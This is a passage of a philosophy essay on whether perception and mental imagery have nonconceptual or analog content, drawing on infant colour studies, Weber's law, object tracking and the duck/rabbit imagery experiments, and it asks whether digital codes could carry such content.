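Firestone and Phillips also note that infants may be able to think about colours but not do so. Wilcox's later work makes this plausible. An experimenter showed babies a red cup used to pour salt and a green cup used to pound a peg. Babies of nine and a half months looked longer when a red ball turned green after they had seen two such demonstrations. Babies of seven and a half months did so after three.

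Green argues in *Perceptual Categorization and Perceptual Concepts* that it is simpler to suppose the babies already had colour concepts and learned that colour was relevant than to suppose they acquired the concepts in a few minutes. Block replies that they may have acquired something like a concept during the training, and that even if they did, it may play no part in their seeing. Block has some support, because training with red and green tended not to carry over to other pairs of colours in babies younger than nine and a half months. It should have carried over if it had merely drawn their attention to colour in general.

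Green's better evidence comes from a 2009 study by Zsuzsa Káldy and Erik Blaser that involved no such training. Babies might find a change of shape more striking than a change of colour, so the researchers began by showing nine-month-olds pairs of objects and recording which they looked at first. This let them choose a colour difference, from yellow to a redder shade, that attracted as much attention as a chosen shape difference. They then showed other nine-month-olds an object going behind a screen for two seconds. These babies looked longer when it reappeared with either a new shape or a new colour, and their surprise at the colour lasted over more trials.

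In another study, seven-and-a-half-month-olds noticed a ball changing colour if it also became lighter or darker, as usually happens outside the laboratory. Green suggests that babies ordinarily apply concepts to colours but ignore many changes, because the same object can look different in sun and shade. Alternatively, they may use a colour concept in seeing the ball but not in predicting what will come out.

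If surprise shows that babies use concepts, these studies count heavily against premise 2. But the babies could instead be comparing the ball with something like a remembered image. Green accepts that if the babies' expectations are nonconceptual, the experiments support neither side. Block's argument therefore depends on two claims that are hard to combine. Expectations must involve concepts, or the missing surprise would not be evidence that babies lack colour concepts. But the surprise that babies do show must not reveal colour concepts that they had all along.

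The argument also depends on what counts as a colour concept. Butterfill holds in *Categorical Perception and Knowledge* that children acquire colour concepts two years or more after they begin to perceive colours categorically, and that they need colour words to do it. Mabel Rice reported in 1980 that most of the two- and three-year-olds she taught needed over a thousand trials to learn the difference between "red" and "green". On Butterfill's standard, premise 2 holds for much longer than Block says, and no experiment with nine-month-olds could refute it. But Nancy Soja found in 1994 that many two-year-olds who did no better than chance with colour words could use colour to tell their own toy from the experimenter's. These children seem to have been thinking about colour without words for it.

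### Sorting without categories

Green also challenges premise 1. Infants may be more sensitive to differences between blue and green than to differences among blues without representing anything *as* blue. On some views, perception is only partly conceptual, and we need concepts to represent categories such as blue but not to see particular shades. The argument from fineness doesn't count against these views. Block's argument would refute them, but only if infants do represent categories.

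Suppose the visual system treats certain typical shades as more likely than others, and so sees every shade as slightly closer to a typical one than it is. Psychologists call this a perceptual magnet effect. To illustrate, place shades on a line with a typical blue at 0 and a typical green at 10, and let a shade at $x$ look as though it were at

$$p(x) = x - 0.8\sin\left(\frac{2\pi x}{10}\right)$$

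Shades at 0.5 and 1.5 then look about 0.6 apart, and shades at 4.5 and 5.5 look about 1.5 apart, although both pairs are one unit apart. A blue patch would therefore stand out more against green than against another blue. The formula assigns each shade a position, but no part of it represents blue in general.

Some evidence for such an effect comes from adults. In a 2015 study by Gi-Yeul Bae and colleagues, people matched a coloured square to a shade on a colour wheel. Even when they could see both at once, they tended to choose shades closer to the best examples of colours such as blue and green. The tendency was stronger when they had to remember the square. Skelton's method also relies on memory, since the baby must compare a new colour with one she saw earlier. The categories it reveals may therefore come partly from memory rather than perception.

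The magnet effect has not been shown to be the right explanation, and Green doesn't say that it has. Green only needs the data to fit both explanations. This helps the view that only categorising requires concepts. It doesn't help McDowell's view, which Green does not defend, that seeing particular shades also involves concepts.

### Vision sealed off from knowledge

Block allows that knowledge and language can influence perception without making it conceptual. Raftopoulos and Müller disagree. They think a stage of vision has nonconceptual content if and only if its processing is cognitively impenetrable, meaning that what a person believes, wants or knows can't directly affect it. They say that if concepts influenced every stage, there would be no nonconceptual content, and no philosophical argument could show otherwise.

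Raftopoulos and Müller think that early vision meets the condition, citing the timing of brain responses. Signals from the eye reach the first visual area of the cortex after about 40 milliseconds. Around 100 milliseconds, the brain responds alike to words and meaningless strings of consonants, and about 50 milliseconds later its responses to them begin to differ. It registers what a word means only at about 250 milliseconds. They conclude that vision extracts colour, size, movement and the shape of surfaces as seen from the viewer's position before concepts can affect it. This corresponds roughly to the middle stage in David Marr's theory of vision. They exclude an object's full three-dimensional shape, because recovering it seems to draw on knowledge of particular objects.

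Attention is a problem for Raftopoulos and Müller's claim that early vision is cognitively impenetrable, because attention affects visual processing after only 70 to 90 milliseconds and our beliefs often determine what we attend to. Someone who believes that the oven should go off at six may look at the clock. Raftopoulos and Müller reply that her belief determines where she looks but not what she sees there. Lyons, in *The Cognitive Impenetrability of Early Vision*, finds the claim hard to assess because its terms can mean several things. He argues that Raftopoulos needs a single criterion for early vision, not a mixture.

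Toribio, in *Nonconceptualism and the Cognitive Impenetrability of Early Vision*, accepts for the sake of argument that early vision is sealed off from cognition, but denies that this shows it is nonconceptual. Whether a state is sealed off depends on what causes it, while whether it is nonconceptual, in the sense philosophers have argued about, depends on what concepts someone must have to be in it. So a state could be sealed off and still be conceptual. If an experience represents the world to a person only when it can give her reasons, as McDowell thinks, she may need concepts to have it, even if they have no effect on her visual system. Similarly, a chess move counts as checkmate only because of the rules, although the rules don't physically move the pieces.

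This half of the objection depends on a view about reasons that most nonconceptualists reject, but the other half doesn't. Tye has pointed out that our concepts may influence how the visual system divides the duck-rabbit drawing into parts. Once it has done so, he thinks, the way the drawing looks is fixed, and the concepts do not become part of the content. Someone with no concept of a rabbit could see the drawing divided in the same way. If so, concepts can influence the experience, but nobody needs the concept of a rabbit to have it.

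Raftopoulos answers that the concept acts only by directing attention, so its influence is indirect. Perhaps this is how the duck-rabbit works. But this explains only the cause of one person's experience, and the question was whether someone else could have the same experience without the concept. If "nonconceptual" just means "sealed off", the thesis is trivially true. Raftopoulos recognised this as Toribio's main point in his reply in *Nonconceptual content* (2014).

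His research with Müller still matters to the debate because, if early vision works without help from concepts, it is more plausible that a creature without concepts could see colours and surfaces as we do. The timing data are then evidence for nonconceptual perception, though they don't define it.

### The grey banana

In 2006 Thorsten Hansen and colleagues asked people to adjust the colour of pictures of fruit until the fruit looked grey. People tended to make a banana slightly blue. A grey banana apparently still looked a little yellow, so they added blue to cancel the yellow. Knowing what colour bananas usually are seems able to change how a banana looks. That would be a case of cognitive penetration, the direct influence of cognition on perception that Raftopoulos and Müller rule out for early vision.

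Another explanation is that the effect was on people's judgments about the picture rather than on how it looked. Or the visual system might have learned to associate the banana's shape with yellow. Block prefers this second kind of explanation for many effects of familiar colours, and thinks the association need not amount to knowledge. He uses the same idea to explain why six-month-olds prefer normally coloured faces, which might otherwise suggest that they know what colour faces are.

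If the participants' knowledge did make the banana look yellower, that would count against the claim that knowledge doesn't affect colour perception, but it wouldn't show that the experience has conceptual content. As far as colour goes, the experience represents the surface as slightly yellow, and someone who had never heard of bananas could have an experience with that content by looking at a surface that really was slightly yellow. Fiona Macpherson argues that cognitive penetration of this kind is compatible with nonconceptual content, and Tye's account of the duck-rabbit supports the same conclusion. To support conceptualism, the experiment would have to show that nobody could see that faint yellow without the concept of a banana or of yellow, but it tested only people who had both.

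## Analog and picture-like representation, and whether digital symbols can carry it

Someone who looks at a greyish banana and someone who only thinks about one may both represent it as slightly yellow. For Block, they differ mainly in format, since seeing is picture-like and thinking typically uses something like sentences. Philosophers often draw a similar contrast by calling perception analog and thought digital. This suggests a quick argument against computational models of perception. A digital computer has only finitely many discrete symbols, and perhaps no set of them can carry what an analog state carries. The argument depends on what "analog" means, and Beck (2023), in *Contents and Vehicles in Analog Perception*, finds dozens of competing accounts.

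### One photograph and one caption

Suppose a digital photograph on a screen shows a mug on a table, and the caption reads "The mug has coffee in it."

Fred Dretske, in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), defined "analog" relative to a particular fact. A signal carries the information that a mug has coffee in it in digital form if it carries no more specific information about the mug, and in analog form if it does. A caption reading "The mug has coffee in it" carries this information in digital form, while a photograph of the mug carries it in analog form because it also records how full the mug is and what colour it is. But the same caption carries the less specific information that the mug isn't empty in analog form, since it also specifies that the contents are coffee, so printed words can be analog in Dretske's sense.

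In the mirroring sense, a representation is analog if some quantity in the vehicle varies with the quantity it represents. The photograph is analog because brighter parts of the mug appear as brighter parts of the picture. The caption is not, because the word "coffee" stays the same size however full the mug is. Psychologists usually mean this by "analog," and the word has this sense below except where Dretske or continuity is mentioned.

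Nelson Goodman held that a system of representation is analog only if there is always a third value between any two. Marking someone's height on a rope meets this condition, because the mark could fall anywhere. A photograph on an ordinary screen doesn't, because each point has one of 256 levels of brightness, with nothing between level 130 and level 131. David Lewis made the same point with a clock whose hands move in small jumps. The angle of the hour hand mirrors the time, but not continuously.

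The photograph is therefore analog in both Dretske's sense and the mirroring sense, although a computer stores it as a string of digits. If perception is analog in a way that digital symbols can't carry, that is probably because it is continuous. But the best evidence that perception is analog supports only the claim that it is analog in the mirroring sense.

### Weber's law

This evidence comes from a regularity in people's mistakes. According to Weber's law, the smallest difference in a magnitude that a person can notice is a fixed fraction of that magnitude:

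$$\frac{\Delta I}{I} = k$$

If $k$ is 0.02 for the brightness of lights, a viewer who can just tell a light of 100 units from one of 102 can just tell a light of 1,000 from one of 1,020. Telling a 4-inch line from a 5-inch line is about as easy as telling a 40-inch line from a 50-inch one. The law also applies to loudness, weight and duration, and to the number of things in a group of more than three.

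Babies show the pattern for number long before they can count. In a study described in *Compositionality and constituent structure in the analogue mind* (Clarke 2023), Fei Xu and Elizabeth Spelke showed six-month-olds displays of eight dots until they lost interest. The babies then looked longer at sixteen dots, or at four, but not at twelve. By nine months, babies can tell apart numbers in the ratio 2:3. In another study, five-year-olds who couldn't yet count properly saw some blue dots disappear behind a block, and then had to say whether there were more blue dots or more red dots on the screen. They did best at a ratio of 4:7, worse at 4:6 and worst at 4:5. They did just as well when the experimenters replaced the red dots with a series of tones, which have no surface area to compare. Some critics still doubt that the system behind these abilities represents number, but *The Number Sense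 Represents (Rational) Numbers* (Clarke and Beck) defends the view that it does.

Beck argues that analog vehicles explain Weber's law. Suppose the brain represents the length of a line by the rate at which certain cells fire, and that this rate is a little unsteady. A 40-inch line usually makes the cells fire 40 times a second, but sometimes 39 or 41. The viewer will then often confuse it with a 39-inch line and hardly ever with a 20-inch one. To get the law exactly, we can suppose that the firing rate $r$ depends on the logarithm of the length, $r = c \ln I$, with the same amount of noise at every length. For two lines,

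$$r_1 - r_2 = c \ln\frac{I_1}{I_2}$$

so how far apart the two rates are, relative to the noise, depends only on the ratio of the lengths.

Suppose instead that the brain stored lengths as binary digits, and that noise occasionally changed a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. The code for 40 is 101000. One change turns it into 100000, the code for 32, but it takes four changes to reach 100111, the code for 39. People should then confuse 40 inches with 32 more often than with 39, but they don't.

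Clarke explains the same idea with buckets. Someone keeps score at a football match by pouring a glass of water into a team's bucket each time that team scores, using glasses that hold 200 to 300 millilitres. If a team wins 2–1, its bucket contains at least 400 millilitres and the loser's contains at most 300, so the winner's bucket is always fuller. If the score is 4–3, the winner's bucket may contain as little as 800 millilitres and the loser's as much as 900. Cupfuls of marbles, which are discrete, would give the same pattern, so Weber's law is not evidence that the brain's magnitudes are continuous.

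Beck accepts that his argument isn't conclusive, but he thinks a digital system would need special assumptions to reproduce the law. That claim seems too strong, because the noise might enter before the encoding. Digital kitchen scales may be off by a gram or two because of the sensor under the pan, but they don't confuse 40 grams with 32. Perhaps only our sense organs are analog, and the brain turns their noisy output into digits.

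Another result counts against this suggestion. When people judge whether a printed numeral is greater than 5, they are faster and make fewer mistakes with 9 than with 6. Block concludes from this that the analog system is at work even when there is no group of things to look at. Both numerals are easy to recognize, so the extra difficulty with 6 must arise after people have recognized it.

### Whether approximate numbers recombine

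If magnitude perception is analog, it may also fail Evans's test for conceptual thought, the Generality Constraint. *The Generality Constraint and the Structure of Thought* (Beck 2011) argues that some mental states can't recombine as the constraint requires, and so have nonconceptual content. Beck's examples were pigeons, but the argument is easier to follow with babies. A six-month-old can represent 8 as less than 16, and presumably 12 as less than 24, because both pairs have the ratio 1:2. If her representations of 12 and 16 were concepts, she could combine them to represent 12 as less than 16. But the ratio of 12 to 16 is 3:4, and she can't tell apart numbers in that ratio.

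Unlike the argument from fineness, this argument would give nonconceptualists support for the content view, because it concerns how a state's parts combine and not merely which concepts the baby has.

Gray (2014), in *Counting-Ish Creatures and Conceptual Content*, replies that pigeons may lack the concept 38 but have the concept 38ish, which is less than 50ish but not less than 40ish. A pigeon that doesn't treat 38 pecks as fewer than 40 may still be able to combine its concepts, because "38ish is less than 40ish" is false on this account. The Generality Constraint requires that a thinker be able to have the recombined thought, not that she accept it.

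Clarke gives a more damaging reply, denying that the ability stops at any ratio. In a study by Emily Sanford and Justin Halberda, adults could tell 50 dots from 51 at better than chance if they had enough trials. The researchers compared a model in which accuracy declines smoothly with one in which people eventually give up and guess. The smooth model better predicted the responses of 398 of the 410 participants. Xu and Spelke's babies may not have had enough trials to show that they could tell 8 from 12. A baby may be able to compare two numbers but often get the answer wrong, just as someone who can add may often get sums wrong. According to Clarke, Beck has since acknowledged the problem.

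Clarke goes further and argues that these analog representations have something like subjects and predicates. When someone sees about six dots, one part of the representation picks out the collection and another represents its number. Adding dots changes only the number part. This shows that a representation could be analog and still have parts that recombine. It doesn't show that a baby can combine "about six" with everything else she can think about, which Evans's condition would require.

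### Block's three claims

Beck claims that perception often represents magnitudes in analog form. Block makes the stronger claim that perception is by nature iconic, nonconceptual and nonpropositional. He allows that a thought may sometimes have these features, as when someone pictures a sofa to work out whether it will fit through a doorway, but says that thinking doesn't require them.

When Block calls perception "nonpropositional," he means that it can't play the role in reasoning that a belief can, because it has no logical structure. Someone can think that a chip isn't red, or that it is either red or green, but she can't *see* it as not red or as red-or-green. Block takes concepts to be the parts from which propositional representations are built, so if perceptions aren't propositional, they aren't conceptual either.

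Block uses "iconic" in a version of the mirroring sense. In an iconic system, such as a mercury thermometer, the representation changes by degrees as the thing represented changes by degrees, and relations among the representations match relations among the things. Fodor had instead defined a representation as iconic if every part of it represents part of what the whole represents, as any piece cut from a photograph shows a piece of the scene. Block thinks Fodor's definition leaves out magnitudes. If a firing rate of 50 times a second stood for a length of time, a rate of 17 times a second would not be one of its parts.

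Block supports his view with an experiment by Ken Nakayama and colleagues, in which two pictures alternate on a screen. The first shows a pair of tilted white bars, and the second shows a pair lower down, tilted the other way. If the bars seem to stand out in front of a black background, people see them move down and rotate, passing through all the angles in between. If the bars seem to lie behind the background, people see a white diamond moving without rotating. Block takes the smooth rotation of the bars as evidence that vision represents objects iconically.

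But the visual system has to work out how the bars most probably got from one position to the other, and solid things don't jump from one angle to another. Green (2023) points out in *The Perception–Cognition Border* that a well-designed system that used an arbitrary symbol for each angle would also represent the bars as rotating smoothly. The experiment therefore doesn't favour either format. Block also relies on experiments with mental images, but the format of those images is disputed.

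### Keeping track of objects

The best-known evidence against Block comes from how people track moving objects. In a typical experiment, several identical shapes move around a screen, and people can keep track of about four of them, even when they change colour or size. Psychologists explain this by supposing that vision opens an *object file* for each object, which follows it and stores information about it. In another experiment, a letter appears briefly inside one of two square frames, and then the frames move. People respond faster to the letter if it reappears in its original frame, as if that frame's file had stored it.

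Green and Jake Quilty-Dunn argue that an object file consists of a store of features, such as the object's colour and shape, and a pointer that stands for the object itself and stays the same when the features change. The pointer works like the word "that". It can't be iconic in Block's sense, because the same kind of pointer may stand for a red square now and a blue circle later, so nothing about it varies with what it stands for.

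Block replies that vision doesn't need a separate pointer. A painting can be *of* the Empire State Building without a label, because of the painter's intentions and the building's role in producing it. Similarly, an iconic representation might stand for a particular object because of how the visual system uses it. On this proposal, the system keeps the representation as long as the object holds together and moves along a continuous path.

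Green answers that tracking doesn't follow this rule. In one study, people tracked shapes that broke into clusters of pieces just as well as shapes that stayed whole. In another, a frame stayed whole and moved smoothly but suddenly changed colour, and the advantage for the letter in the same frame disappeared. Colour usually makes no difference to tracking, but it helps when the whole display suddenly rotates or zooms, so that position becomes a poor guide. No fixed set of features seems to determine when vision treats something as the same object. We would expect this if the system had a separate way of marking sameness.

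Block also argues that psychologists use "object file" for two different things. Some are perceptual and wholly iconic, and others are in working memory, where they acquire conceptual parts. Daryl Fougnie and George Alvarez showed people five coloured triangles for just over a second, and about a second later asked for the colour and tilt of one of them. People often remembered one feature but not the other, which suggests a separate symbol for each. But when the shapes were rectangles, people rarely remembered the height without the width. Block concludes that whether two features are lost together depends on which features they are and doesn't settle the format of the representation. This is a reasonable answer to the memory experiments, but it doesn't help much with tracking, which Block agrees is perceptual.

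### Things that don't come in degrees

Block's definition also makes it hard to explain how seeing something *as* a face, or as inside a box, could be iconic. In a review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Beck points out that if an iconic representation uses one thing that varies by degree to mirror another, it can't represent anything that doesn't vary by degree. One face may be longer than another, but it isn't more of a face. Psychologists do arrange faces by similarity in a "face space", but this only compares faces with each other and doesn't make being a face a matter of degree. We can also arrange concepts by similarity, so a place in such a space isn't enough to make a representation iconic.

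In *Iconicity, 2nd-Order Isomorphism, and Perceptual Categorization*, Gross looks for ways Block could respond. Even if our word "face" doesn't have degrees, what vision represents might. Categorical perception doesn't settle the matter either, because vision may stretch a scale, as in the perceptual magnet effect, without dividing it into separate categories.

Alternatively, Block could give up degrees and require only that iconic representations belong to a family whose members mirror a family of properties. The sounds /b/ and /d/ would then qualify, because each has its place among the other speech sounds. But Gross finds representations that seem to belong to no such family, such as the representation of something simply as an object. Block might say that the same state also represents how rigid and connected the thing is, and that these features do have degrees. Gross compares this to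 a weather map with the word "humid" printed beside a dot for Houston, where the word isn't iconic even though the map is iconic in other ways.

Current defenders of the language of thought make a broader case against wholly iconic perception. They look for several marks of a language-like format, including separate reusable parts and a distinction between a part and the role it plays. For example, seeing a cup inside a box and seeing a box inside a cup involve the same two things and the same relation, with the roles swapped. A system that represents "inside" separately from the things it relates can reuse it for any other pair. But a picture shows the cup in the box without a separate symbol for the relation, so seeing such relations doesn't prove that vision has such a symbol. The evidence has to come from what vision can do with the relation, as it did for tracking.

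The two formats can also occur together. Green borrows an example from Kent Johnson of a system that draws shapes but uses letters for the spatial relations between them, and joins the results with "and". Visual representations could likewise have iconic parts and a few symbols, which would explain why vision is so good at representing magnitudes and can still keep track of an object as it changes. Analog representations also occur outside perception. In *Between Perception and Thought*, Beck describes the long-tailed hummingbird, which often flies more than half a kilometre for nectar. To choose among flowers it can't see, the bird has to consider how quickly each one refills and how long ago it was last empty. Beck thinks it can do this with analog magnitudes alone.

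### How many symbols a viewer needs

If vision mixes formats in this way, a digital computer can handle its language-like parts. The quick argument must then be about the magnitudes, and it depends on their being continuous. Between any two brightnesses there is a third, so there are infinitely many, and a computer with a fixed number of symbols can't have a different code for each. If an experience can represent any brightness within a range, it seems the computer must leave out most of what the experience could represent.

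But a viewer can't tell infinitely many brightnesses apart. Suppose the brightest light she can see is a thousand times as bright as the dimmest, and that she can just notice a difference of 2% anywhere in this range. If we start from the dimmest light and go up by one noticeable step at a time, each step multiplies the brightness by 1.02. The number of steps is

$$n = \frac{\ln 1000}{\ln 1.02} \approx 349$$

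so there are about 350 levels. Eight binary digits, or bits, have only 256 combinations, but nine bits have 512, which is more than enough.

This code is still too simple, because of the problem that red28 caused for demonstrative concepts. Suppose that light A has a brightness of 100, B of 101.5 and C of 103. A and B look the same, and so do B and C, because each pair differs by only about 1.5%. But A and C differ by 3%, which the viewer can see. If lights that look the same must have the same code, then A, B and C all have the same code, although A and C look different. If A and B have different codes, the code distinguishes two lights that look the same. Adding more symbols can't solve this, because having the same code is transitive and looking the same isn't.

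The solution is to make the code finer than the viewer's eyesight, and to treat two lights as matching when their codes are *close*. Let the dimmest light have a brightness of 1, and divide each 2% step into four:

$$c(I) = \text{the whole number nearest to } \frac{4 \ln I}{\ln 1.02}$$

The codes now run from 0 to 1,395, which takes 11 bits. A, B and C get the codes 930, 933 and 936. Suppose the rule is that two lights look different when their codes differ by at least four. Then A matches B, B matches C, and A differs from C, which is what the viewer sees. Rounding can shift the difference between two codes by as much as one, so the rule may go wrong for pairs of lights that differ by about 1.5% to 2.5%. Each extra bit halves the width of this range.

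The viewer's threshold isn't exact either. Beck points out that psychologists set it by an arbitrary standard, such as being right 75% of the time, and that with enough trials people do better than chance on much smaller differences. Someone might try to revive the argument by saying that if there is no smallest difference the viewer can detect, perhaps no finite code is fine enough.

However, the noise that makes the viewer unreliable also hides the steps in the code. Suppose she is right 75% of the time about which of two lights is brighter when they differ by 2%, and that her response to each light varies randomly in the usual bell-shaped way. The typical size of this variation is then about 2.1%. Rounding to quarter steps adds a typical error of about 0.14%. Independent errors combine by their squares, so the total is

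$$\sqrt{2.1^2 + 0.14^2} \approx 2.105$$

The code makes her responses less than a quarter of one per cent noisier. Detecting this increase would take a huge number of trials, and one more bit would make it about four times smaller. A scene of a million points, with three such numbers for each, takes up about four megabytes.

Peacocke could object that the viewer sees the exact brightness of the light. On his view, we perceive magnitudes themselves, and these differ more finely than we can notice, so there are more contents than codes, however many bits we use. But a symbol needn't have the same content every time it occurs. The word "that" can stand for any one of infinitely many lengths, depending on which line the speaker is looking at, and the pointers in object files would work in a similar way. If the viewer's experience can represent an exact brightness because of how it is connected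 to the light, a machine's 11-bit code might do so too, with its content depending partly on the light that caused it. There may be other reasons to doubt that a machine's states have content of this kind, but the limited number of symbols isn't one.

### Whether the code only simulates an analog format

A defender of the argument might accept these calculations but say that the computer only *simulates* an analog state. The binary codes for 930 and 933 are 01110100010 and 01110100101. Neither string is larger than the other in any way that mirrors brightness, and the machine has to calculate that they are close.

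The machine doesn't have to use binary numbers. It could use 1,395 memory cells instead of 11 and switch on one cell for every quarter step, so that light A would switch on 930 cells and light C would switch on 936. Each cell is either on or off, as in any digital computer, but the number of cells that are on increases with the brightness. This is an analog representation in the mirroring sense, not a simulation of one, just as marbles served as well as water in Clarke's buckets. If each cell occasionally switched on or off at random, the total would usually be wrong by only a few. Since the cells count equal *ratios* of brightness, the machine's errors would follow Weber's law.

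The 11-bit version may have the same content even though its vehicle isn't analog. Peacocke now calls the content of a perception analog if the perceiver can't recognise the exact value just by looking. Three strokes are easy to recognise as three, but 29 strokes look much like 28. Because recognition gets harder little by little, Beck instead calls content analog when our ability to recognise a magnitude changes gradually with its size. We could describe such content with Peacocke's scenarios. The experience of seven strokes might include every filling with between five and nine strokes, and the experience of 27 strokes every filling with between 20 and 34.

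On this account, content is analog because of a pattern in what the perceiver can do. An 11-bit machine with a noisy sensor would show the same pattern for brightness. Beck thinks our perceptions have analog content *because* they have analog vehicles, and he may be right about us. But he compares this to the claim that our thoughts recombine because we think in a language of thought, and he accepts that a neural network might produce the same recombination in another way. By the same reasoning, a machine might have analog content without an analog vehicle.

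The format still helps to explain how people see, including which lines they confuse and why damage to certain brain areas disrupts estimates of number but not exact arithmetic. For Block, it also matters to whether a state is a perception. Green notes that on this view, a creature that processed all its sensory information in sentence-like symbols would not perceive, which Green finds hard to believe. Block says he is less certain about robots than about animals, but a robot that represented brightness with a row of memory cells would meet his definition of iconic representation.

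## What imagination contains: images and their interpretation

Block's example of picture-like thinking was someone picturing a sofa to work out whether it will fit through a doorway. But much imagining involves no pictures. A woman who pictures a grey cat under a hedge is doing what philosophers call sensory imagining. If she only supposes that there is a cat in the garden and works out what her dog would do about it, she is doing propositional imagining, because she imagines *that* something is so. Dokic and Arcangeli, in *The Heterogeneity of Experiential Imagination*, give the example of imagining that poverty has been reduced in the world, which needn't involve imagining any sight or sound.

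Neither kind of imagining is mistaken if the garden is empty. Both still have content in the sense used so far, because the garden would have to be a certain way to match what she imagines.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imagination* (2011) explains that philosophers usually compare propositional imagining with belief and sensory imagining with perception. Someone who supposes that there is a cat in the garden can infer that there is an animal in the garden, as she could if she believed it, though she won't normally go out to look for the cat. Someone who pictures the cat is in a state more like seeing it. If beliefs have conceptual content and perceptions have nonconceptual content, this comparison suggests a simple account on which supposing has conceptual content and picturing has nonconceptual content. If picturing does have nonconceptual content, any trouble that perception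 makes for computational models will also arise for some of our thinking.

### Arcangeli's argument

Arcangeli (2020), in *The conceptual nature of imaginative content*, says that many philosophers accept this account, usually without stating it, and haven't given enough reason for it. She argues that both kinds of imagining have fully conceptual content. Picturing differs, on her view, because it alone requires observational concepts, such as *red* or *round*, which we can apply just by looking.

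She seems right that the account needs more support, because the usual arguments about perception don't carry over easily to imagination. In the argument from fineness, Kelly's viewer saw finer differences between shades than she could remember. But someone who pictures a shade from memory presumably can't picture it more exactly than she remembers it, so her images may contain no shades finer than her concepts, even if her experiences do. The argument from learning doesn't help either, since children seem to learn what red is by seeing red things, not by picturing them.

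David Hume described a possible exception, in which a man who has seen every shade of blue except one is shown all the others in order, with a gap. Hume thought that the man could picture the missing shade, even though he has never been able to point to it. But the man could also think of it as the shade between its two neighbours, and Mandik would count that as a concept of it.

It's harder to show that images *are* conceptual. The fact that we can choose what to picture doesn't show it. The woman couldn't decide to picture a cat without the concept of a cat, but she may need the concept only to start forming the image, like Schmidt's address for the bank account, and it need not be part of what the image contains. We also don't choose all our images. A tune can run through the head of someone who is trying to forget it.

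The image also contains more than the woman decided. Reisberg and Chambers (1986), in *Neither Pictures Nor Propositions*, point out that someone can think about a tiger without settling whether it is standing or sitting, or which way it faces, but has to settle such things to picture one, though not whether it is hungry. A conceptualist can answer that the image involves more concepts, such as *sitting* and *facing left*. This is plausible for posture but less plausible for the exact curve of the tiger's back, unless the conceptualist again appeals to demonstratives.

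Arcangeli's proposal about observational concepts distinguishes picturing from supposing, since one can suppose that poverty has been reduced without using any such concept. But it doesn't explain what makes picturing sensory. The woman can suppose that the cat is grey, furry and curled up, using the same observational concepts, without picturing it, so picturing must involve something else. Peter Langland-Hassan thinks it is the format. In *Imagination Between Bats and Cats*, a commentary on his work, Arcangeli reports his claim that sensory imagining re-creates the format of perception, which is presumably picture-like. If so, picturing could differ from supposing even if all the content involved were conceptual.

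### Picturing a thing and imagining seeing it

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers who write on the subject agree that images resemble perceptions in content. They explain this resemblance differently. Peacocke suggested in 1985 that to picture a cat is to imagine, from the inside, the experience of seeing one. He meant the underlying idea to cover more than the senses. As Dokic and Arcangeli explain, he thought imagining playing the *Waldstein* sonata may involve re-creating the pianist's experience of her own actions.

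If Peacocke is right, a full description of what the woman imagines must include how the cat looks in the imagined experience. So if seeing a cat has nonconceptual content, that content is part of what she imagines, whether or not her own state is much like seeing. The claim that she imagines an *experience* is the weak point. A three-year-old can picture a cat, and it isn't obvious that the child is imagining anything else.

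Paul Noordhof, in *Imaginative Content*, rejects the thesis that picturing a thing depends on imagining an experience of it, but still holds that images are perspectival and resemble the corresponding experiences. On his view, an image differs from an experience by representing less, which is partly why a pictured cat doesn't seem to be present. Dominic Gregory, in *Showing, Sensing, and Seeming* (2013), similarly holds that mental images, like pictures, show how things look from some point of view. Martinis (2024), in *Defending (Perceptual) Attitudes*, argues that mental states have an attitude as well as a subject and a content, so seeing a cat and picturing one differ in attitude and not only in content.

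On any of these views, images inherit nonconceptual content only if perception has it. A conceptualist about perception could accept all the resemblances and conclude that images are conceptual too.

Arcangeli (2024), in *Book Symposium*, discusses Bence Nanay's view that mental imagery is perceptual processing that sensory input doesn't directly trigger. Imagination can use this processing, but so can other capacities. If Nanay is right, images might have nonconceptual content even if imagining, which uses them, always involves concepts.

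### The cat behind the suitcase

A person can use the same image to imagine different things. Suppose the woman pictures a suitcase standing in a hall. She can use this image to imagine a suitcase, to imagine a suitcase with a cat completely hidden behind it, or even to imagine hallucinating a suitcase. The multiple-use thesis is the claim that one image can have several such uses. Noordhof defends it against objections by Kathleen Stock.

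Peacocke, who discussed the suitcase in 1985, thought that the imagined experience is the same in each case and that something like supposition supplies the rest. His later notion of a scenario makes this precise. Let $S$ be the set of ways of filling the space in front of the woman that fit how the suitcase looks in her image, and let $C$ be the set of those with a cat behind the suitcase. A scenario doesn't specify what lies behind a surface, so some fillings in $S$ include a cat and others don't. When she imagines only the suitcase, what she imagines is $S$. When she adds the cat, it is

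$$S \cap C$$

The image supplies $S$ both times. Nothing in it could supply $C$, since the cat is out of sight.

At least some of the difference must come from concepts added to the image, even if the image's content can also change. When we watch a real cat walk behind a suitcase, we keep track of it, and this may be part of perception and not a separate thought. The woman could likewise picture the cat walking out of sight. But she can also keep the image fixed and decide that the hidden animal is a cat, then a small dog, then a cat that belongs to her sister. No picture of a suitcase distinguishes these, and even a picture of the cat before it was hidden would not show whose it was.

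The image without the cat may still contain concepts. Finke, Pinker and Farah (1989), in *Reinterpreting Visual Patterns in Mental Imagery*, note that a picture of Richard Nixon could represent Nixon, a president, or just a man. Similarly, the woman's image could equally well represent a cardboard box painted to look like a suitcase, so perhaps *suitcase* is as much an addition as *cat*. Finke and colleagues compare an image to a picture with a caption, and the question is whether someone can replace the caption. We can certainly do this with a drawing, but we can't do it with an image if the image is nothing but its caption.

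### Looking for the rabbit in an imagined duck

Chambers and Reisberg tested this in 1985 with the duck/rabbit drawing. They first showed people other ambiguous figures, so that everyone understood how a figure can have two readings. Then they showed the duck/rabbit for five seconds, long enough to memorise it but usually too short to find both readings, and asked people to form a mental picture of it. After another practice figure, they asked people to recall the image and find the second animal, giving hints such as to look at the left or right side.

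None of the fifteen participants found the other animal in their mental image. When the researchers then asked them to draw what they had imagined and look at the drawing, all fifteen found it. People who had never seen the original could also find both animals in these drawings. In further tests with the duck/rabbit and two other figures, nobody reversed a mental image in forty attempts, but people reversed their own drawings in thirty-six of the forty.

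Reisberg and Chambers explain this by arguing that an image is a thought in a particular form. Someone thinking about tigers doesn't have to inspect her thought to find out what it is about, and it would be absurd for her to say that she might be wrong. In their view, she doesn't have to inspect an image to find out what it is an image of, either. Unlike a drawing on paper, which anyone can look at afresh, an image exists only as its owner understands it, so if she understands it as a duck, it contains no rabbit for her to find.

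### The umbrella

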